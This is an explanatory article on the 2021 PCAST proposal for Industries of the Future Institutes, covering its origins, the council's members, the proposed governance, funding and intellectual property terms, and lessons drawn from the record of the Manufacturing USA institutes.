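# The 2021 PCAST proposal for Industries of the Future Institutes

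## Where the proposal came from

In January 2021, in the last weeks of the first Trump administration, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) proposed a new kind of research institute in its report *Industries of the Future Institutes*. PCAST is a panel of mostly outside experts that advises the US president. Companies, universities, government laboratories and non-profit organisations would be partners in each institute. Each institute would do research that combines at least two of five fields: artificial intelligence (AI), quantum information science, advanced manufacturing, advanced communications and biotechnology. The administration called these fields the Industries of the Future (IotF), and PCAST named the institutes after them. No one is known to have set up an IotF Institute.

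The idea for the institutes began in a February 2019 speech by the president's science adviser. PCAST recommended them in a June 2020 report and published a separate report on them about six months later.

### The council

Most presidents since Dwight Eisenhower have kept a panel of scientists to advise them, and George H. W. Bush appointed the first one called PCAST in 1990. Donald Trump did not re-create the council until his executive order of 22 October 2019, more than 33 months after Barack Obama's council last met, as Thomas and Ambrose noted in *Trump Reconstitutes the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2019).

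The order, published in the Federal Register as *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2019), made the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) the council's chair and let the president appoint up to 16 more members, who received travel expenses but no pay. The Department of Energy (DOE) supplied money and staff, and the council would end after two years unless the president extended it.

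PCAST was an advisory body. It could answer questions from the president, gather ideas from researchers, companies and state governments, and serve as the advisory panel that two earlier laws require, one on computing and one on nanotechnology. It had no research funds to distribute and no authority over any agency. The executive order establishing it also left the legal powers of the departments and the budget role of the Office of Management and Budget unchanged. PCAST's recommendations are therefore not binding, and an institute can be created only if someone with a budget acts on them.

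Six of the first seven members came from business. Dario Gil directed IBM Research, A.N. Sreeram managed research at the chemical company Dow, and Shane Wall was chief technology officer of HP. Catherine Bessant ran operations and technology at Bank of America, H. Fisk Johnson headed the household-products maker S. C. Johnson, and Sharon Hrynkow was chief scientific officer of Cyclo Therapeutics, which works on rare diseases. The seventh, K. Birgitta Whaley, was a chemistry professor at Berkeley who also held a post at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a DOE lab.

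Six more academics joined PCAST over the next eight months. The first two were engineering professors, Shannon Blunt of the University of Kansas and Dorota Grejner-Brzezinska of Ohio State. The others were Theresa Mayer, who led research at Purdue University, the cancer researcher Hussein Tawbi, the roboticist Daniela Rus and the astrophysicist Abraham Loeb. Gil left in mid-2020 for the National Science Board, which governs the National Science Foundation (NSF). When PCAST approved the institutes report at its December 2020 meeting, it had seven academics and five members who had come from companies. Nearly all the members had therefore worked in one of the kinds of organisation that the institutes were meant to bring together.

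Kelvin Droegemeier, the OSTP director and a meteorologist from the University of Oklahoma, chaired PCAST. He created PCAST's first subcommittee of students, postdoctoral researchers and early-career professionals. The ten-member subcommittee contributed to the final report.

### The five fields

The White House used "Industries of the Future" as a slogan before it became a research agenda. A White House fact sheet of 7 February 2019, *America Will Dominate the Industries of the Future* (2019), promoted the phrase eight months before the council existed. The list of industries initially had four entries, which were AI, quantum information science, 5G telecommunications and advanced manufacturing. *PCAST Seeks Quick Ways to Drive 'Industries of the Future'* (Thomas, 2019) reports that by the council's first meeting, on 18 November 2019, Droegemeier was counting synthetic biology as a fifth.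 Two months later, OSTP's testimony to a Senate committee, *Industries of the Future* (2020), listed the fifth field as biotechnology as a whole. By summer 2020, "5G" had been broadened to advanced communications, and the list then stayed the same.

Quantum information science uses the behaviour of matter at the smallest scales to compute, take measurements and send information; quantum computing is its best-known branch. PCAST's members used "advanced manufacturing" to mean things like 3D printing and "digital twins", computer replicas of a whole factory on which engineers can try out changes. Advanced communications covers 5G and other wireless networks. The members' discussions of biotechnology ranged from vaccine design to more precise crop spraying.

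The list consists of fields the administration wanted to promote. It came with no criteria for deciding what else might belong, and PCAST's own recommendations on the fields dealt mostly with AI and quantum computing.

### The "alpha institutes" speech

Droegemeier floated the idea behind the institutes on 15 February 2019, four days after taking office, in a Washington speech to the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which was holding its yearly conference there. He argued that American science still ran on habits formed after the Second World War, when only the federal government could act on a large scale. According to the technology news site GeekWire, he told the audience that only the government could have answered Sputnik in 1957, but that today the answer might come from a private company, perhaps even a startup. He wanted a policy that covered research in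 all four sectors (industry, universities, government and non-profits) and got them to work together.

*Droegemeier Outlines Agenda in First Speech as OSTP Director* (Thomas, 2019) quotes one of his suggestions, to "rekindle those famous blue sky industrial research labs of the past". "Blue sky" research has no product in view yet. GeekWire's report gives Bell Labs, where the transistor was invented, as the example, but in the reporter's words rather than in a quotation from the speech.

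The modern version would be a set of institutes, provisionally called "alpha institutes", where leading researchers from different sectors would work together on very large problems. Droegemeier's examples were space exploration, climate change, the eradication of disease, and longer and healthier lives. Universities and colleges would house the institutes. Industry and non-profits would pay for most of them, and simpler intellectual property rules would make it easier to take part.

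Rush Holt, the physicist and former congressman who then ran the AAAS, liked the speech but was noncommittal about the institutes. "At the moment, it's just talk," he told GeekWire. Droegemeier's promise in the same speech to cut administrative burdens, which he thought cost researchers a few billion dollars a year, drew a sharper objection. Andrew Rosenberg of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told the magazine Eos that regulations some people consider unnecessary are ones others see as protection against harassment, unsafe work or the misuse of funds. Droegemeier had said that he meant only burdens known to be wasteful, which leaves open who decides which ones are. Rosenberg was not talking about the alpha institutes, but his concern applies to them too, because light regulation remained part of the design through the final report.

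### From the speech to the June 2020 report

When the new council first met, in November 2019, one year of the presidential term remained, and Droegemeier wanted quick results. He told the members to make recommendations that somebody could act on, rather than write long, detailed reports as earlier councils had. Their work would cover the Industries of the Future, the scientific and technical workforce, and the role of the federal laboratories.

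He also brought back his own idea in a new form. He complained that American research had "a lumbering, slow, cumbersome, bureaucratic framework" and thought it could produce much more even at existing levels of government spending. He suggested that the council might recommend an alternative framework, built around the Industries of the Future, in which the four sectors would collaborate in new ways. He said the framework was "much more than a pilot, it actually is an experiment at scale."

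Chris Fall, who directed DOE's Office of Science, gave the council a different diagnosis at the same meeting. He pointed out that contractors run all but one of DOE's laboratories, which already gives the laboratories substantial authority to form partnerships with other sectors. But they lacked people with time to use it. The contracting staff and lawyers had a backlog of ordinary grants and contracts, and nobody had told them to stop and work out something new. Thomas reports that Fall proposed a stronger push from government leaders and more capacity at DOE to follow through. If Fall was right, better staffing of the existing system could have achieved much of what Droegemeier wanted without a new kind of institute.

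In February 2020, Blunt presented four "bold ideas" to PCAST from its subcommittee on laboratories, including a national laboratory for advanced manufacturing and another for biotechnology. PCAST's *Summary of the Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors* (2020) for 3 and 4 February also records a timetable. The short-term work included better models for handling intellectual property and a remedy for "budget atomization", the splitting of a laboratory's funds into ever smaller project allotments. In the medium term, the subcommittee wanted a National Laboratory "sandbox", a place for experiment, devoted to the Industries of the Future. In the long term, it aimed to scale up advanced manufacturing.

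By June these pieces had merged into a proposal for a new type of institute, in which hundreds to thousands of researchers from all sectors would combine two or more of the five fields. Sreeram, who now chaired the subcommittee, told the council on 30 June that this was its main recommendation. He suggested two candidates for the first "flagship" institutes, one combining AI with advanced manufacturing and the other combining AI with biotechnology. They look very much like the two laboratories proposed in February, with AI added. The subcommittee wanted the government to adopt a policy soon on how to design and set up the institutes. According to PCAST's *Summary of the Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors* (2020) for that day, the members adopted the whole report by a unanimous voice vote.

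The report *Recommendations for Strengthening American Leadership in Industries of the Future* proposed the institutes in its second part. PCAST also asked for $500 million over five years for quantum computing centers open to outside researchers, and for at least one NSF AI institute in every state, at an estimated $1 billion over five years. Those AI institutes are easy to confuse with the IotF Institutes, but they were a separate proposal to extend a programme that NSF had already begun.

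Schwarber (2020), in *PCAST Delivers Roadmap to Spur 'Industries of the Future'*, noted that the proposed institutes resembled the alpha institutes. But Droegemeier had started from a list of humanity's biggest problems, whereas PCAST started from the administration's list of favoured technologies, which it still hoped to apply to disease and the environment. Droegemeier had also wanted his institutes at universities, while PCAST wanted DOE to choose the institutes by competition and administer them. According to Fall, DOE's staff had no time for new arrangements.

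"This is not a report that is going to sit on a shelf," Droegemeier told the members.

### The follow-up report and its standing

Over the next six months the council worked out what such an institute might look like. Three people presented the result at an online meeting on 18 December 2020. Mayer made the case for the institutes and set out their goals. Grejner-Brzezinska covered their management, funding and intellectual property. Emily Rinko, co-chair of the early-career subcommittee, spoke about mentoring and asked that the institutes set aside time for it from the start.

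PCAST's *Summary of the Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors* (2020) reports that in the discussion that followed, several members gave further reasons to support the plan and none objected. The council then approved the report unanimously, subject to copyediting, which is why the vote took place in December but the report was published in January. At the same meeting, Michael Kratsios, the government's chief technology officer, spoke hopefully about the Industries of the Future Act, a separate bill on federal spending in these fields that had not yet become law.

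Joe Biden had won the election six weeks before the vote and would take office 33 days after it, so most of the people who would have to act on the report had not asked for it. PCAST made modest claims for the report. Its slides for the meeting, *Industries of the Future Institutes* (2020), offered the framework to funders as "preliminary guidance" and to organisations that might want to join as a starting point for discussion. The framework was "not intended to be prescriptive" and offered broad outlines and inspiration. An institute could adopt some of the suggested features and leave out others, although PCAST expected all institutes to share a few, such as a board of directors. OODA Loop's *Opportunities for Advantage* reproduces a line from the published report that says an institute could form around "any major challenge and combination of IotF areas".

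In one respect this was a step back from June, when Sreeram's subcommittee had wanted a policy soon. In December the council had far more detail, but it recommended asking people for their views. Its first proposed step was a "possible" request for information, a notice in which a federal agency invites written comments from anyone interested. It also suggested that professional associations, the National Academies (which advise the government on science) and others could hold sessions on the idea, and that there could be town hall meetings to hear from researchers and prospective partners. The slides included no dates for these steps and didn't specify an agency to carry them out.

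## What would count as an IotF Institute, and why PCAST wanted one

PCAST left most of the details open, but it had a fairly definite idea of what an IotF Institute was. An institute would have four features:

- Its research would combine at least two of the five fields.
- It would have core partners from all four sectors.
- Its work would run all the way from foundational research, which is basic research with no known practical use, to products on the market.
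- It would operate with very little regulation and paperwork, and its researchers could change direction easily.

In the passages that OODA Loop quotes from the published report, PCAST said every institute would have to cover "at least two of the five IotF topical areas" and include participants from each sector. The December slides set no threshold for how light an institute's administration had to be. In those slides, PCAST argued that the institutes would be unique because they would both have core partners from every sector and cover every stage of research and development.

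PCAST wanted the sectors to share oversight of each institute, ideally as equals, so a company that merely paid a university for a study would not count as a core partner.

### How other institutions compare

DOE's 17 National Laboratories work in many fields and do much foundational research. But they are government institutions, and even the universities and companies that run some of them under contract do so on DOE's behalf. *Turning the Page* (2013), which the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) wrote with one left-leaning and one conservative think tank, describes the laboratories' primary mission as meeting research needs that the private sector does not. So the laboratories lack core partners from the other sectors. Their work also tends to stop well short of the market. Sreeram's subcommittee concluded in *New Models of Engagement for National Laboratories* (2020),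 the slides for PCAST's June meeting, that invention was "omnipresent" in the laboratories but that they had trouble with commercialisation and large-scale innovation. The subcommittee also wanted to reduce their administrative load, which means they lacked the fourth feature as well.

The institutes of Manufacturing USA, a federal network, come closer. In each one, companies, universities and government work together to develop new manufacturing technology, such as 3D printing or biofabrication (making living tissue and other biological products). An institute for biofabrication even combines two of the five fields. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Restoring U.S. Leadership in Manufacturing*, three federal agencies spend a combined $200 million or so a year on the institutes, and industry and the states match that amount. Manufacturing USA puts the typical federal investment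 in an institute at $70 million to $120 million, with at least one dollar from other sources for every federal dollar. But the institutes lack foundational research, because industry drives the choice of technology, and companies that pay part of the bill have little reason to pick problems with no known use.

NSF had seven AI institutes by December 2020, and its director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, told the council that they partnered with industry, according to PCAST's *Summary of the Public Meeting* (2020). NSF's slides *Industries of the Future* (2020) describe a competition in which applicants proposed institutes on set themes, with the Department of Agriculture and several other agencies as NSF's partners. Universities lead these institutes, and companies join them. The institutes need to work in only one of the five fields, AI, and can apply it to a subject outside the five, such as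 farming. They do research and training, so they also lack the last stage, bringing products to market.

DOE's quantum research centres were just starting. Kratsios told the June meeting that DOE, NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) were at various stages of setting up AI and quantum centres, according to PCAST (2020). National Laboratories lead the DOE centres, with universities and companies as members, so the centres bring sectors together. But they focus on quantum information science and are not required to combine it with another of the five fields.

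Bell Labs in its best decades had almost everything else that PCAST wanted. Its staff did basic physics and designed equipment for the telephone network, and its researchers had unusual freedom. But it belonged to a single company, AT&T, whose telephone monopoly paid for it. PCAST thought this was why nobody could simply build another. In its June report, as quoted by Schwarber, the council wrote that such laboratories had been lost to a world of risks and complexities that "no one entity could overcome".

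Blunt brought up Bell Labs again in December, as a model for "reverse translation", in which problems found in practice prompt new basic research. AT&T could get that feedback because it owned every stage, from physics research to telephone exchanges. An IotF Institute would have to get it from partners with different owners and goals, which is harder to arrange.

### The two flagships

The flagship for AI and advanced manufacturing, one of two proposed in June, would start with generative design. An engineer gives a computer program the requirements for a part, such as carrying a certain load and weighing less than a kilogram, and the program generates many shapes that would work. The engineer then chooses among shapes that nobody would have thought to draw.

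The manufacturing institute would also work towards what PCAST called Factories of the Future. These would use 3D printing to make parts on demand, including for on-the-spot repairs. They would also have digital twins, computer replicas used to predict how a product or machine might fail before it was built. PCAST wanted to extend the replicas beyond the factory to its whole supply chain, from raw materials to the delivery of finished goods. It expected AI, and eventually quantum computing, to handle the complexity.

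The other flagship was for biotechnology. Schwarber writes that it would apply AI to understanding how diseases spread, finding treatments and vaccines faster, and "biosphere sustainability". The subcommittee's slides add advanced manufacturing, so the institute would have combined three of the five fields. Its scientific aim was a better fundamental understanding of what happens inside the cell, because PCAST reasoned that therapies, food security and defence against biological threats all depend on it.

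Both flagship institutes meet PCAST's criteria on paper, but the biotechnology institute better shows why someone might want all four features together. A vaccine can start with a question about proteins that companies wouldn't fund research to answer, but producing it takes a factory, which a university couldn't run.

PCAST was much less definite about size, and gave a range of 100 to 3,000 researchers for the first institute. An institute of 100 would be the size of a large university centre, while one of 3,000 would be comparable to a National Laboratory and need a very different budget and management.

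### The argument for a new institution

PCAST did not set out its case as a formal argument, but its June and December presentations together amount to this:

1. Industry, universities, government and non-profits do their research too far apart.
2. Large gains lie where the five fields meet.
3. The National Laboratories, the obvious place to bring sectors and fields together, suffer from budget atomization and restrictive funding rules.
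4. Therefore the country needs a new kind of institution.

The claim about the sectors depends on each having something the others lack. Universities do foundational research but seldom have the means to apply it on a large scale. Companies have the means, but foundational research is risky for them because nobody knows in advance whether it will lead to anything useful. PCAST thought companies would take the risk more readily if they shared it. Loeb told the December meeting that academic researchers and business leaders lacked contact with each other, and that the institutes would show those leaders the newest research opportunities. Droegemeier said that universities generally train students to become professors, and that the institutes would introduce them to other careers.

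The government was already paying for centres that joined several sectors, including Manufacturing USA and the new AI and quantum centres, which is the obvious objection to the proposal. PCAST's own June report cited NSF's Quantum Leap Challenge Institutes and a quantum industry consortium set up by NIST as activities that fitted its aims for quantum research. The subcommittee answered that the IotF Institutes would be "complementary to established federally supported programs".

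That answers the charge of duplication, but it doesn't address the option of extending a programme that already works. The government could have had most of an IotF Institute by adding a basic research arm to a biofabrication institute, without creating a new programme. PCAST did recommend this kind of extension for NSF's AI institutes, which it wanted in every state.

PCAST offered less evidence for the claim about the fields. The June slides have a diagram of the five fields and a statement that their convergence "promises to accelerate progress". The best concrete case is the "Accelerated Discovery Workflow" for research that PCAST described elsewhere in the June report. According to Schwarber, an AI system first searches what scientists already know about a problem. Classical or quantum computers then simulate the promising possibilities. Finally, AI models generate new candidates, and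 experiments test them. PCAST suggested using the method to speed up the Materials Genome Initiative, a federal programme to discover new materials and put them to use. OODA Loop reports that Lewis-Burke Associates, a lobbying firm for universities, drew attention to a pilot institute built around this workflow.

The workflow is a good example of what AI and quantum computing might do together. But it would discover materials, and materials science is not one of the five fields. An institute that used AI to find better battery materials would not qualify unless it added quantum computing or another of the five fields, even if the research didn't need it. So the example is a stronger argument for research across fields in general than for PCAST's rule.

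The argument about the National Laboratories is more specific and concerns budget atomization, the splitting of research money into many small allotments. Suppose a laboratory has $100 million for a broad area of research. If the money comes as a single sum, the director can move some of it partway through the year when an experiment turns up something unexpected. If it comes as 200 allotments of $500,000, each for a stated project with its own proposal and reports, the director can move very little, and the researchers spend more of their time on paperwork. This does the most harm to the research PCAST wanted, which crosses fields and changes direction. Restrictive rules about what the money may pay for make the problem worse.

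But the government could change the rules if they are the problem. Seven years before PCAST's proposal, ITIF and its two partners had argued for reforming the laboratories to move them "past their Cold War roots". The administration had also promised direct reform. Rittenberg noted in *New White House science director, reports* that OSTP committed in early 2019 to carry out the findings of a draft NIST paper on getting inventions out of federally funded research. This commitment included fewer regulatory and administrative burdens, more private involvement and new tools for transferring technology.

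PCAST favored both reform and new institutes, and its subcommittee had also planned a remedy for budget atomization. A decent reason to do both is that an institute with lighter rules could test them before the government changed the rules for everyone. PCAST called the institutes a "proving ground", and Droegemeier said in December that they would let people step outside the traditional administrative framework. But such a trial needs a comparison. The December slides listed new knowledge, useful technology and benefits such as well-paid jobs as criteria for judging the institutes, but included no plan to check whether a National Laboratory with the same money and freedom would have done as well.

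Critics in Congress thought the main threat to American research was the cuts that the administration itself kept proposing, and that new institutes would not make up for them. Rittenberg pointed out in 2019 that federal research spending was below its peak, whether measured in inflation-adjusted dollars, as a share of the economy or as a share of the federal budget. Droegemeier argued that this was not a problem because industry was spending more.

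PCAST argued for the institutes on the grounds that companies find foundational research too risky, so industry can't be relied on to fund it. At the December meeting, PCAST member Loeb asked Panchanathan how NSF would overcome the funding challenges for blue sky research, and Panchanathan promised that NSF would get more resources. A new kind of institute can make better use of a research budget, but if the budget shrinks, it also has to compete for funding with the universities and laboratories that are supposed to be its partners.

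PCAST also wanted the institutes to enlarge the technical workforce. In December, Mayer listed this among the main challenges they would address. Each institute would retrain local workers and help them find jobs, and would run activities for people with little experience of science. These activities are worthwhile, but they don't require an organisation that combines quantum computing with biotechnology, and they add to the work of an institute that is supposed to have a small administration.

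### Who would be in charge

In June 2020, PCAST wanted DOE to be in charge of the institutes, with other agencies' laboratories taking part. This made sense because the proposal came from a subcommittee on the National Laboratories, and most of the subcommittee's examples of wasted potential were DOE's.

PCAST also wanted the institutes to use the least restrictive contracting authority among those of DOE, NASA and the Defense Department. All three agencies can make some agreements outside the ordinary federal purchasing rules, which are slow and detailed, but the terms differ by agency. Under PCAST's plan, an institute administered by DOE could use another agency's authority if that agency's terms were less restrictive. This was the most practical part of the June design because it let institutes avoid the restrictive rules without waiting for them to be reformed.

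The subcommittee also wanted the institutes to serve as regional hubs for technology and jobs. It suggested using Opportunity Zones, which are poorer areas where investors get tax breaks, to attract partners and growth.

By December, DOE no longer had a special role. PCAST's slides for that month's meeting did not assign the institutes to any department, and the minutes do not record anyone proposing one. Several federal agencies would provide seed funding to start the institutes. A new National IotFI Office would help the institutes learn from one another and work together. It would also offer certificate courses in the five fields, in person and online, which the institutes' staff would help teach.

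These duties are modest. PCAST's slides did not give the office the power to choose, inspect or close institutes, and did not say which part of the government would house the office. So it would have connected institutes that others had already decided to create, rather than replacing DOE as steward.

PCAST did not explain the change in its presentation. The change makes some sense, because the five fields do not all belong to one department. The National Institutes of Health would have at least as much interest in a biotechnology institute as DOE, and the Commerce Department might want one for manufacturing. The change would also spare DOE some of the work that, according to Fall, it did not have the staff to do.

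The disadvantage of involving several agencies is that none of them has to act first. Manufacturing USA draws on three agencies and still functions, but each of its institutes has its own sponsoring agency, which runs the competition and signs the agreement. PCAST's December plan had the agencies and the network office, but no sponsor for the first institute.

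## How the public-private partnership was meant to work

Founding an IotF Institute would have begun with its board. PCAST also expected each institute to have a full-time executive director. The rest of the management would be small, so that most of the money went to research.

PCAST wanted the sectors, ideally, to be equal partners in oversight. The simplest reading is that each sector would get the same number of board seats, so on a board of 12, companies would have three votes in total, as would non-profits. But PCAST also expected the participants to pay for most of an institute in the long run, and companies would probably pay the most. A company that covers a third of the budget may not be satisfied with one vote in 12. If votes were instead allocated by funding, companies could vote to drop the foundational research. Equal seats protect that research but give companies less reason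 to pay for it.

### An LLC and a charity

PCAST thought a limited liability company (LLC) was probably the best legal form for an institute. The owners of an LLC, called members, can normally lose only what they have put in. They sign an operating agreement, which can settle almost anything, including who contributes cash or equipment, who votes on what, and how the members divide the income. PCAST wanted this freedom because an institute would manage several kinds of money, such as contributions from its partners and licence fees from products.

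An institute could also set up a charity alongside the LLC, under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. The charity would pay no tax on most of its income, and donors could deduct their gifts from their taxable income. Its earnings could not "inure" to the benefit of any private shareholder or individual. It could pay salaries and buy services at a fair price, but it would have no owners and could not distribute a surplus. By contrast, PCAST's slide on the LLC describes benefits "inuring back to the IotFI participants".

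Licence fees from a new enzyme could therefore go through the LLC to the companies and universities that developed it, while a family foundation would fund student fellowships by giving to the charity. Congress has set up charities alongside several federal research agencies for similar reasons. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency-Related Nonprofit Research Foundations and Corporations* lists private donations and a flexible way to form research partnerships among their intended benefits. The LLC and the charity would have to keep their money separate, because the charity could lose its tax exemption if it passed donations to the LLC's member companies.

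The federal government might not be able to join an institute's LLC as an ordinary owner, because a federal agency generally needs permission from Congress to create or acquire a corporation. Universities and companies can own an LLC together. For example, the University of California and the engineering company Bechtel are both members of the LLC that runs Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, but DOE is the LLC's customer, not a member. A federal agency could perhaps have a board seat at an institute without owning anything, or take part through the contractor that runs a laboratory. PCAST's slides leave this to the founders.

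### Who would pay

The institutes would start with federal seed money, but PCAST said that "over time" most of their funding would come from non-federal participants, in proportions that would vary by institute. State and local governments could contribute to attract an institute to their area.

The Opportunity Zones in the June report would bring in private investors. An investor who puts a capital gain into a fund for one of these zones can postpone the tax on that gain and, after ten years, owes no tax on the growth of the new investment. This tax break helps developers who build laboratories to rent out and people who invest in startups near the institute. It does little for foundational research, because that research seldom produces a taxable gain.

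In June PCAST had given costs for the quantum centres and NSF AI institutes it requested, but neither report seems to have given one for the IotF Institutes. The December slides contain no amount for the seed funding and no date by which the partners would take over. Even a rough total is hard to estimate, because PCAST's range for the size of the first institute was so wide. Assuming a researcher costs $300,000 a year including equipment and overheads, an institute of 100 people would cost $30 million a year and one of 3,000 would cost $900 million.

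Companies were the most likely source of non-federal money. A National Laboratory spends federal money, so its contribution would not relieve the taxpayer. Universities get more of their research money from the federal government than from any other source. The slides offer non-profits "direct engagement" with an organisation doing advanced research, which gives them little reason to contribute a large sum. PCAST made its most detailed offer to companies. In the January report, as quoted by OODA Loop, it promised them a competitive edge "through IP generation and access", and help with testing and commercialising products, which small firms often cannot afford. If an institute took on a challenge on the scale of the Manhattan Project, companies could license the inventions made along the way.

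### Intellectual property

These promises depended on the partners agreeing on who would own what. PCAST recommended a master agreement for each institute. Under such an agreement, partners normally accept standing terms when they join, then negotiate only what is specific to each project. The terms have to cover both the intellectual property (IP) that each partner brings and the foreground IP, which the partners create together. PCAST wanted the agreement to be "simple, customizable, flexible, and reasonable". The first two are hard to combine, because each term that partners can change is another term they may have to negotiate.

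PCAST also wanted stronger protection for AI-related property such as software, without making it harder to share within the institute. Its one concrete suggestion was that an independent, neutral party could hold complex data sets. Suppose three competing drug makers each have records of failed production batches. They won't share these records with each other, but all three would benefit from a model trained on the whole set. The neutral party could train the model and give it to all three without showing any company's records to the others. It would need a budget and every partner's trust, and the slides list no candidates for the role.

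The June report proposed that a company paying all of a project's costs would dictate the intellectual property terms, while a company paying part of them would negotiate over ownership and royalties.

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a chemical company wants an institute to design an enzyme with the help of AI. The project costs $4 million in salaries, materials and running costs, and the enzyme eventually brings in $50 million of sales a year.

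- **The company pays the whole $4 million.** It dictates the terms, so it takes the patent and pays no royalties. The institute has covered its costs but gets nothing from the sales.
- **The company pays $1 million and the institute pays $3 million.** Now they have to bargain. The institute might keep the patent and license it to the company for 3% of sales. That is $1.5 million a year, and the institute recovers its $3 million in two years. A company that bargained harder might get the patent itself and pay a 1% royalty. The institute would then receive $500,000 a year and need six years to recover its money.

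The rule allows either bargain in the second case. It also gives companies a reason to pay the full cost of projects they are confident about and share the cost of those they doubt. At a 3% royalty, the company would have saved $1.5 million a year by paying the other $3 million at the start. The institute would therefore earn its royalties mostly from the doubtful projects, which makes royalties a poor replacement for federal money.

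Letting the company dictate terms could also be against the public interest, because taxpayers may have built the facilities it uses. Suppose the enzyme project occupied a quarter of a $100 million laboratory for a year, and the laboratory will last 25 years. The laboratory costs $4 million per year of use, so the project's share is $1 million. Adding the $4 million the company spent on the research brings the project's full cost to $5 million, of which the company paid 80%. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, the government normally gets a free licence to inventions made with its research money, but it might get none here, because on paper the company paid for all the research.

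The price could include the building, so that a company either pays the full $5 million or has to negotiate. That is a better answer than saying the public benefits anyway from the enzyme and the jobs. But charging the full cost drives partners away. The National Academies' *A Vision for the Manufacturing USA Program in 2030 and 2035* (2026) notes that DOE's laboratories must recover their full costs from joint work with the manufacturing institutes. Two of the laboratories have facilities that can test electrical and heating systems at factory scale, but an institute that develops such systems can't use those facilities because neither side can cover the cost. PCAST would have had to choose between protecting the taxpayer's investment and getting companies to use it. Its rule also depends on a definition of "all costs" that founders would have had to write themselves.

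### Staff and evaluation

PCAST said in its December minutes that researchers would move "seamlessly" between the institute and their home employers. An engineer might spend two years at an institute and then return to her company. But employment contracts usually give employers rights to their employees' inventions, so both the institute and her company could claim the same invention unless the master agreement said otherwise.

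The institutes would recruit at home and abroad. They would pay interns, students and fellows enough for people without family money to take part. Researchers could choose their mentors and have several from different sectors. Droegemeier added that the mentors would need mentoring too. PCAST's slides cite research that links mentoring to higher completion rates for science and engineering degrees, and to better job performance by the mentors. This doesn't prove that mentoring causes these outcomes, since successful people may be more likely to mentor.

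Rinko wanted institutes to set aside half a day a week for mentoring. That is a tenth of a working week, so an institute of 1,000 researchers would give up the equivalent of 100 of them. The retraining programme for local workers would also need money, which partners may not want to provide. At a workshop for the National Academies' study, several people from federal laboratories said they could not meet or justify the required contribution to education and workforce projects.

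To judge its progress, an institute could write a ten-year strategic plan and a shorter business plan with annual goals and measures. PCAST wanted progress measured "with low administrative burden" and suggested updating the strategic plan "bi-annually", which can mean twice a year or every two years.

### The record of Manufacturing USA

Manufacturing USA, which an earlier PCAST helped bring about, had already tried much of this design. In 2011, under President Obama, the council began recommending a network of manufacturing institutes to help inventions cross the "valley of death" between early research and commercial use. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has reviewed the network every few years. According to GAO's *Advanced Manufacturing* (2025), each institute was originally meant to support itself within five to seven years.

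In May 2019, GAO reported that all 14 manufacturing institutes expected generally negative effects if their base federal funding ended, such as a shift towards short-term projects for industry. Later that year, Congress changed the law so that the Commerce Department and DOE could renew their awards. The Defense Department, which considers its institutes exempt from that law, could renew its own. By December 2024, the three agencies had renewed agreements with 12 institutes. The government was therefore already moving away from seed funding for manufacturing institutes a year before PCAST proposed it for the Industries of the Future.

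PowerAmerica, a DOE institute for power electronics, shows why. It had used up its base funding by April 2021, while DOE was still deciding whether to renew any of its institutes, and it did not get a final new award until late 2024. Its yearly project spending fell from $19 million in fiscal year 2019 to under $4 million in 2023, and its staff shrank from 12 people to four, its officials told GAO. Two other DOE institutes went more than a year without an agreement. One of them, which works on composite materials, kept operating partly because it had about $20 million left over. DOE blamed the delays on a reorganisation, its change of mind about renewals, higher-priority awards and a shortage of staff. Fall had warned PCAST about the staff shortage in 2019.

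Manufacturing USA (2026) reports that $160.4 million of base federal funding in fiscal year 2023 drew in more than $379 million from other sources, or about $2.40 for every dollar of base funding, but those sources include other federal money. According to GAO, the nine Defense Department institutes received $729 million that year, of which $93 million was base funding and 83% was other federal money, making the total about 96% federal. One institute's award of more than $350 million raises that share, but it is above 90% even without the award. The Defense institutes, the largest group, therefore reduced their reliance on base funding mainly by finding other federal customers. The Commerce and DOE institutes had a more even mix. These figures count only cash, and members also contribute equipment, software and staff time that can be worth tens of millions of dollars.

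The National Academies found that an institute's sponsor nearly always cuts its funding sharply after the first term, leaving enough for basic operations and a few projects. The institute then depends on funding for individual projects, each with a specific use in mind, which pushes its research towards "nearer-term, more-focused applications". The institutes had predicted this shift in 2019.

The most serious problem for PCAST's funding model is that it relied on companies and the other partners to take over most of the cost of institutes that would do foundational research as well as development. Manufacturing institutes work on late-stage development, and a few of the members whom GAO interviewed said that even for this work, it would have been difficult or impossible to persuade their companies to pay the full cost. Donations to the charity might have paid for some of an IotF Institute's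 research, and royalties for a little more, but neither looks like enough to fund a sizable laboratory.

Most people who have studied the manufacturing institutes have concluded that federal funding should continue. Bill Bonvillian, Michael Szczupak and David Adler, in rebuilding.tech's *Reforming the Advanced Manufacturing Institutes*, want funding restored to at least the level of the first five years. The National Academies found that other countries run permanent manufacturing institutes and fund them on a much larger scale. They also concluded that having one agency fund and direct each institute gives the best incentives, because the agency needs the results. PCAST instead proposed seed funding from several agencies.

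The evidence is stronger for PCAST's belief that the sectors would work together. All 22 members GAO interviewed said that their institutes made collaboration easier, and some said that competitors could share information there because the institute was neutral. One project was close to what PCAST had in mind. A university researcher developed a faster way to preserve vaccines, using material from a large drug company that the researcher would otherwise have struggled to get. The work led to a patented technology and a startup. However, GAO did not choose the 22 as a representative sample, and paying members probably view an institute more favorably than those who left.

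Members are not equal partners, because most institutes sell membership in tiers, and the higher tiers can come with better access to the IP from projects. By GAO's count, small and medium-sized businesses made up 47% of members in 2024, universities 23%, large businesses 14%, and federal laboratories, non-profits and others 15%. In December 2021, GAO reported that the cost of membership could keep smaller manufacturers out. Seven institutes have since told GAO that they had cut their fees, and two had given lower tiers some higher-tier benefits, such as IP access. PCAST's equal partnership would avoid this hierarchy, but its slides don't mention dues or what a small firm would have to contribute.

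PCAST's master agreement addresses a problem that the manufacturing institutes have had, but only within a single institute. According to the National Academies, the institutes' IP agreements and other terms differ so much that they hinder joint projects between institutes. Some DOE laboratory leaders said that their contracts with DOE conflicted with the institutes' terms, which made collaboration difficult "or even intractable". Idaho National Laboratory solved this by getting DOE to change the laboratory's contract. If each IotF Institute had customised its own agreement, the same conflicts could have arisen between them, and a National Laboratory might have been unable to sign.

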